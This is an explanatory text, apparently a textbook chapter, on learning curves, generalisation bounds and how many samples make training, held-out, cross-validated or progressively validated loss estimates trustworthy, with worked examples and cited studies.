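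Dipping can occur in linear classifiers because they minimise a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, while the curve shows the 0–1 loss. If the class does not contain the correct rule, the line that minimises the convex loss can have a higher error rate than a line that a small sample sometimes produces by chance. More data then leads the learner to the worse line.

ERM can get worse with more data even when the model has only one weight and the learning curve measures the same loss that ERM minimises. Viering and Loog cite proofs for the squared, absolute and hinge losses. For example, suppose the target is always 1, the input is 0.1 with probability 99.9% and 1 otherwise, and the model predicts w times the input. Under squared loss, the best weight is about 9.18, with a true risk of 0.074.

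| Samples | Expected true risk of ERM |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 |

Without the rare input, ERM yields w = 10, which has a true risk of 0.081. In a sample of 100, a single rare input lowers w to 5.5 and raises the risk to 0.22, because squared loss gives it a hundred times the influence of a common one. Up to about 100 samples, extra data mainly increases the chance of drawing a rare input. By 1,000 samples, the rare input appears at about its true frequency, and the risk falls again.

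### A learner that produces power laws

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model with exponents other than 1/2 and 1. His learner memorises the label of every item it has seen and counts as wrong on any new one. If item i has probability θᵢ and labels contain no noise, its expected error after n samples is

θ₁(1 − θ₁)ⁿ + θ₂(1 − θ₂)ⁿ + …,

the probability that the next item is new. For m equally likely items, this is about e^(−n/m), an exponential curve.

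Words and many other things follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−(1+s)) for some s > 0. The learner has probably seen the items whose probability is well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The boundary lies at about i = n^(1/(1+s)). The total probability of all items beyond the k-th is of order k^(−s), so the error is of order

n^(−s/(1+s)).

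The exponent is 1/2 when s = 1 and 1/3 when s = 0.5. The 0.236 measured on educational web text would correspond to s ≈ 0.31. The exponent depends only on how quickly the probabilities fall, and it is always below 1. If they fall exponentially, the error is of order 1/n.

Since the learner's class has infinite VC dimension, the power law comes from this particular distribution. The training loss is always zero, so the generalisation gap shrinks at the same rate as the test error.

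Unlike a neural network, Hutter's learner never generalises from one item to another, so the match in shape does not show that networks learn this way. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently derived the same exponent. Novikov also shows that a mixture of exponential curves with different speeds gives a power law, whether the speeds differ between learners or between directions in the weights of one model. The resulting curves are practically indistinguishable, so a measured exponent alone cannot identify the mechanism.

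## How many samples make the training loss trustworthy

Someone who has only a training loss, and no held-out examples for a learning curve, needs to know how large n must be before that loss is a good estimate of the true risk. For a classifier under the 0–1 loss, the table gives sample sizes that the class-wide bounds prove sufficient for the training error to be within 0.05 of the true error with 95% confidence. The bounds in the VC rows limit only how far the training error can fall below the true error.

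| Chosen using the sample | Sufficient samples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one predictor fixed in advance | 738 | usable |
| The best of a million listed candidates | 3,501 | usable |
| A member of a class with VC dimension 10 | about 406,000 | valid but very loose |
| A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs (VC dimension 1,001) | about 39 million | valid but very loose |
| A network with one million 32-bit parameters | about 4.4 billion | no information at ordinary sample sizes |

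The figure for one fixed predictor is about twice what a normal approximation requires when the true error is 50%, and about five times when it is 10%. If the only concern is underestimating the true error, 600 samples are enough for one predictor and 3,363 are enough for a million.

The VC figures are much less precise. For VC dimension 10, the coin-toss example needed about 640 samples to bring the average gap down to 0.05, so the real worst-case requirement could be hundreds of times smaller than 406,000. With 20,000 samples, the training error may well be accurate even though this bound does not guarantee it.

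The figure for the network comes from counting the 2^(32,000,000) possible settings of its bits. With 50,000 training images, the bound adds about 14.9 to an error that cannot exceed 1, and the added term stays above 1 until n reaches 11 million. A sharper bound for the whole class would not help enough. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with a million parameters that can fit any labels on about 498,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10. By the coin-toss argument, a guarantee for that whole class requires at least about 32 million samples. Compression bounds use the size of a compressed file instead of the parameter count, and require about 139 samples per bit for this target.

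None of these figures is the number of samples at which a particular network's training error becomes close to its true error. A network that fits every training label has a training error of 0 whether its true error is 2% or 50%.

### Held-out examples

Held-out examples play no part in choosing the model. As Seldin explains in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, replacing a held-out example with a fresh one leaves the trained model unchanged, while replacing a training example may change it. We can therefore treat the trained model as a fixed predictor when we test it on held-out data, and 738 held-out examples are enough for the guarantee, whatever the model's size. If the model rarely errs, the estimate is more accurate than the guarantee requires. At a true error of 2%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

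Holding out examples leaves fewer for training. If excess risk falls as 1/√n, holding out 738 of 10,000 examples raises it by about 4%, but holding out 738 of 1,000 nearly doubles it. Retraining on all the data afterwards usually reverses this increase, but the measured error is still that of the earlier model.

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. It splits the data into K blocks, trains K models, each on all blocks but one, and tests each model on the block left out. Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, analyse a predictor that picks one of the K models at random for each new input. They prove that the average of the K test errors is at least as accurate an estimate of this predictor's error as one held-out block is of its model's error, and strictly more accurate under mild conditions. But their version of Hoeffding's inequality still uses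 only n/K test examples, so a guarantee to within 0.05 with ten blocks takes 7,380 examples in total.

They also show that the estimate can fail badly when K equals n, which means leaving out one example at a time. Suppose a learner predicts "positive" for every input if it has seen an even number of positive examples, and "negative" otherwise. It gets every left-out example right if the total number of positives is odd, and every one wrong if it is even. The estimated error is therefore always 0 or 1, whereas the true error is always 1/2 if half of all examples are positive.

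### Using the same held-out set again

A held-out set stops being independent of the model once somebody uses it to make a choice. In Seldin's example, a person tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes the result, trains a neural network, tests it on the same examples and keeps the network because it did better. The network's test error is therefore biased downwards.

If all the candidate models are fixed before any results are seen, the union bound accounts for choosing among them with only a slightly wider margin of error. With 100 models and 10,000 test examples, every measured error is within 0.020 of the true one with 95% confidence. The bound is much weaker if each new model depends on earlier results, because it must then cover every model that any sequence of results could have led to. Each measured error has 10,001 possible values, so there are up to 10,001^99 possibilities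 for the hundredth model, and the margin widens to 0.21.

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, which could have greatly inflated the reported accuracies. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14 on ImageNet.

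| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance cannot explain these drops, because 10,000 new images determine accuracy to within about 1 point at 95% confidence. The ranking of the models hardly changed and the better models lost less, whereas overfitting to the old test sets should have hurt the most heavily tuned models most. Each extra point of accuracy on the original set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool. The comparison cannot distinguish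 a harder test set from a bias of the same size in every model.

The new ImageNet images were matched to the old ones using selection frequency, a measure of image quality based on human judgements. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that errors in measuring selection frequency had biased the comparison. After they remeasured it and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

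Reusing a test set does little harm partly because models make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models agree far more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and they proved a bound that accounts for this. Suppose two models with an accuracy of 75% are tested on 10,000 images. If exactly one of them is right on only 5% of images, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.61 if they erred independently. An unusually easy test set therefore tends to raise both scores and rarely changes which model scores higher.

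### Scoring each example before training on it

A learner that sees each example once does not need a held-out set, because it can predict each example and record the loss before training on it. Blum and colleagues call this progressive validation, and prove that Hoeffding's inequality holds for m examples scored this way just as it does for m held-out examples. The model that scores example i has been trained only on earlier examples, so its expected loss on example i is its true risk.

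In the experiment, each example had 1,000 yes/no features, one of which always equalled the label. The learner discarded every feature that had ever disagreed with a label and took a majority vote of the rest. Each example removes about half of the remaining features, so the error stays near 50% until about ten examples and then falls quickly to 0. Near that threshold, progressive validation gave a much better predictor than holding out ten examples.

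The average of the recorded losses estimates the average true risk of the successive models, not the risk of the last one. If the risk falls as 1/√n, the average over the whole run is about twice the final risk. The average over only the last tenth of the run is about 2.6% above the final risk, and in a run of 7,380 examples it still includes 738 losses.

For convex losses between 0 and 1, the survey *Online Learning* (2018) quotes a guarantee for the predictor obtained by averaging the successive weight vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true risk is at most the average recorded loss plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). At δ = 0.05, this added term is 0.05 with 2,397 examples, about four times the 600 required by Hoeffding's one-sided formula. More examples are needed because the underlying inequality allows each loss to deviate over a range of 2 instead of 1.

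In one-pass training of a language model, each batch loss is already an unbiased estimate of the current model's true risk, provided that the batch is independent of the current weights given the data distribution (Aitchison, 2024, *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*). One pass over independent examples meets this condition if nobody chooses their order by looking at them. Using each example only once limits the number of training steps. For example, the dataset of 581,012 examples in *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) allows 2,269 steps with full batches of 256.

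The same recorded losses can also be used to choose between models. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) calls this rolling validation and proves that, under its conditions, the method eventually picks the better of two learners if their excess risks differ by enough. *Large-scale linear hypothesis testing for high-dimensional online M-estimation* (2026) uses it to select a tuning parameter as data arrive in batches. The program scores all the candidate models on each batch before refitting them, and needs to store only their running losses and current coefficients.

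Recomputing the loss on all the training data after the pass gives a different number, which can be higher or lower than the true risk. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* constructs a problem in which each step raises the loss on many earlier examples but on almost no later ones. Later examples don't correct the step, so the recomputed training loss stays high, while the true risk and the average loss recorded before each update are both close to zero.

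### Repeated passes

From the second pass onwards, the current weights depend on the examples used to evaluate them, so Aitchison's condition fails. The training loss is then biased in the same way as the loss of an ERM predictor. This happens early in many experiments. According to *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), the first pass is only 0.5% of training on CIFAR images and 1.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR, small batches gave the highest training loss and the lowest test loss, so choosing the method with the lowest training loss would have been a mistake.

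The training and held-out losses of language models also diverge when text is scarce. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports a single run in which a model with 336 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean text. Its held-out loss was lowest after about five passes, at 4.89 nats, and rose to 7.61 nats after 32.

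Repeated examples can still be worth a lot. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how many fresh tokens, seen once, would give the same held-out loss as a run with repetition. On web text, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With one billion unique tokens and four passes, repeated tokens were worth 0.59 fresh tokens on average for the largest model with a fresh-data comparison, so its four billion training tokens were worth about 2.8 billion fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones at about four or five passes for runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for runs with 300.

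The three billion repeated tokens provide no evidence about the model's performance beyond that from the one billion unique tokens. A sample size quoted for training can therefore be far larger than the one to use in Hoeffding's formula.

A model can predict well despite a large gap between its training and test loss. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares networks trained on repeated data with networks trained for the same number of steps on fresh data, and finds that their test errors stay close even when the gap is large. Repeating data makes the training loss an unreliable estimate of the test loss well before it makes the model's predictions much worse.

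### Dependent samples

Ten copies of each example make n ten times larger without adding any information. Partial dependence works in a milder way. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual ones. Suppose a test set has k documents of m tokens each, and the losses on any two tokens in the same document have correlation r. The effective sample size is then

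km / (1 + (m − 1) r).

For k = 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with a within-document correlation of r = 0.05, the effective sample size is about 1,960, not 100,000. Doubling the length of every document raises it only to about 1,980, and it can't exceed k/r = 2,000 however long the documents are. Raising it much further requires new documents.

In a time series where the correlation between losses is multiplied by r with each additional step between them, a long sample of n observations has an effective size of about n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.9, it takes about 14,000 observations to match 738 independent ones.

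These formulas describe the variance, so they suit a normal approximation, but Hoeffding's inequality does not hold with the effective size in place of n. A safe guarantee treats each document as one sample, as in the first bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, and requires 738 documents for the target of 0.05.

Dependence between the training and test data is a separate problem. If neighbouring observations fall on both sides of the split, the model has nearly seen the test set. Chai and Xiong removed every training passage that exactly matched a test passage, though this does not catch paraphrases. For product reviews collected over time, Seldin suggests training on the earlier reviews and validating on the later ones if change over time matters.

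Progressive validation can be used when the samples are somewhat dependent, but it then estimates only the expected loss on the next item given the previous ones, as in the token-level risk of language models. When a model processes a long document in order, this loss can be much lower than its risk on a new document.

### A different distribution in use

The error on data from one source does not determine the error on data from another. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. If a fraction q of the examples in use comes from a source absent from the training and test data, the error in use under the 0–1 loss can differ from the true error on the original distribution by as much as q. For example, if the measured error is 5%, a fifth of the new inputs come from such a source and the model errs on 40% of those, the error in use is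 12%. More examples from the original source would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

The ImageNet replication shows that even a small change in distribution can move accuracy far outside its confidence interval. The 95% interval for the best model's accuracy on the original images ran from 82.5% to 83.2%, but its accuracy on the new images was 72.2%, although both sets came from the same website and a similar period. The interval was valid for images selected in the original way. Measuring the error on the new distribution requires labelled examples from it, and 738 are again enough.

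### A procedure

1. **Fix the quantity.** This means naming the loss, the model and the population of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss on held-out training-style text rose with the number of passes while accuracy on reasoning benchmarks improved. Models trained for 32 passes finished about 89% of their answers, compared with 24% after a single pass. Choosing the number of passes by held-out loss would have favoured the worse reasoners.
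2. **Count independent samples.** The unit is whatever was drawn independently: a document, a patient or a customer. Copies, overlapping windows and repeated passes do not count.
3. **Choose the estimate.** After a single pass, the losses recorded before each update are free. After several passes, a held-out set is the simplest choice, or cross-validation if data are scarce. The training loss itself is enough only if the class is small compared with n, as with a short list of candidates.
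4. **Compute the error.** With M models compared on n independent samples and a loss between 0 and 1, every estimate is within √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that nobody used the results to design the models.

Suppose a shop compares 200 classifiers on 20,000 held-out reviews by 1,500 customers, having trained the classifiers on other customers' reviews. Counting each review as an independent sample gives a margin of error of 0.015, but the independent samples are the customers, so the margin is 0.055. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 1,798 customers, however many reviews each writes.
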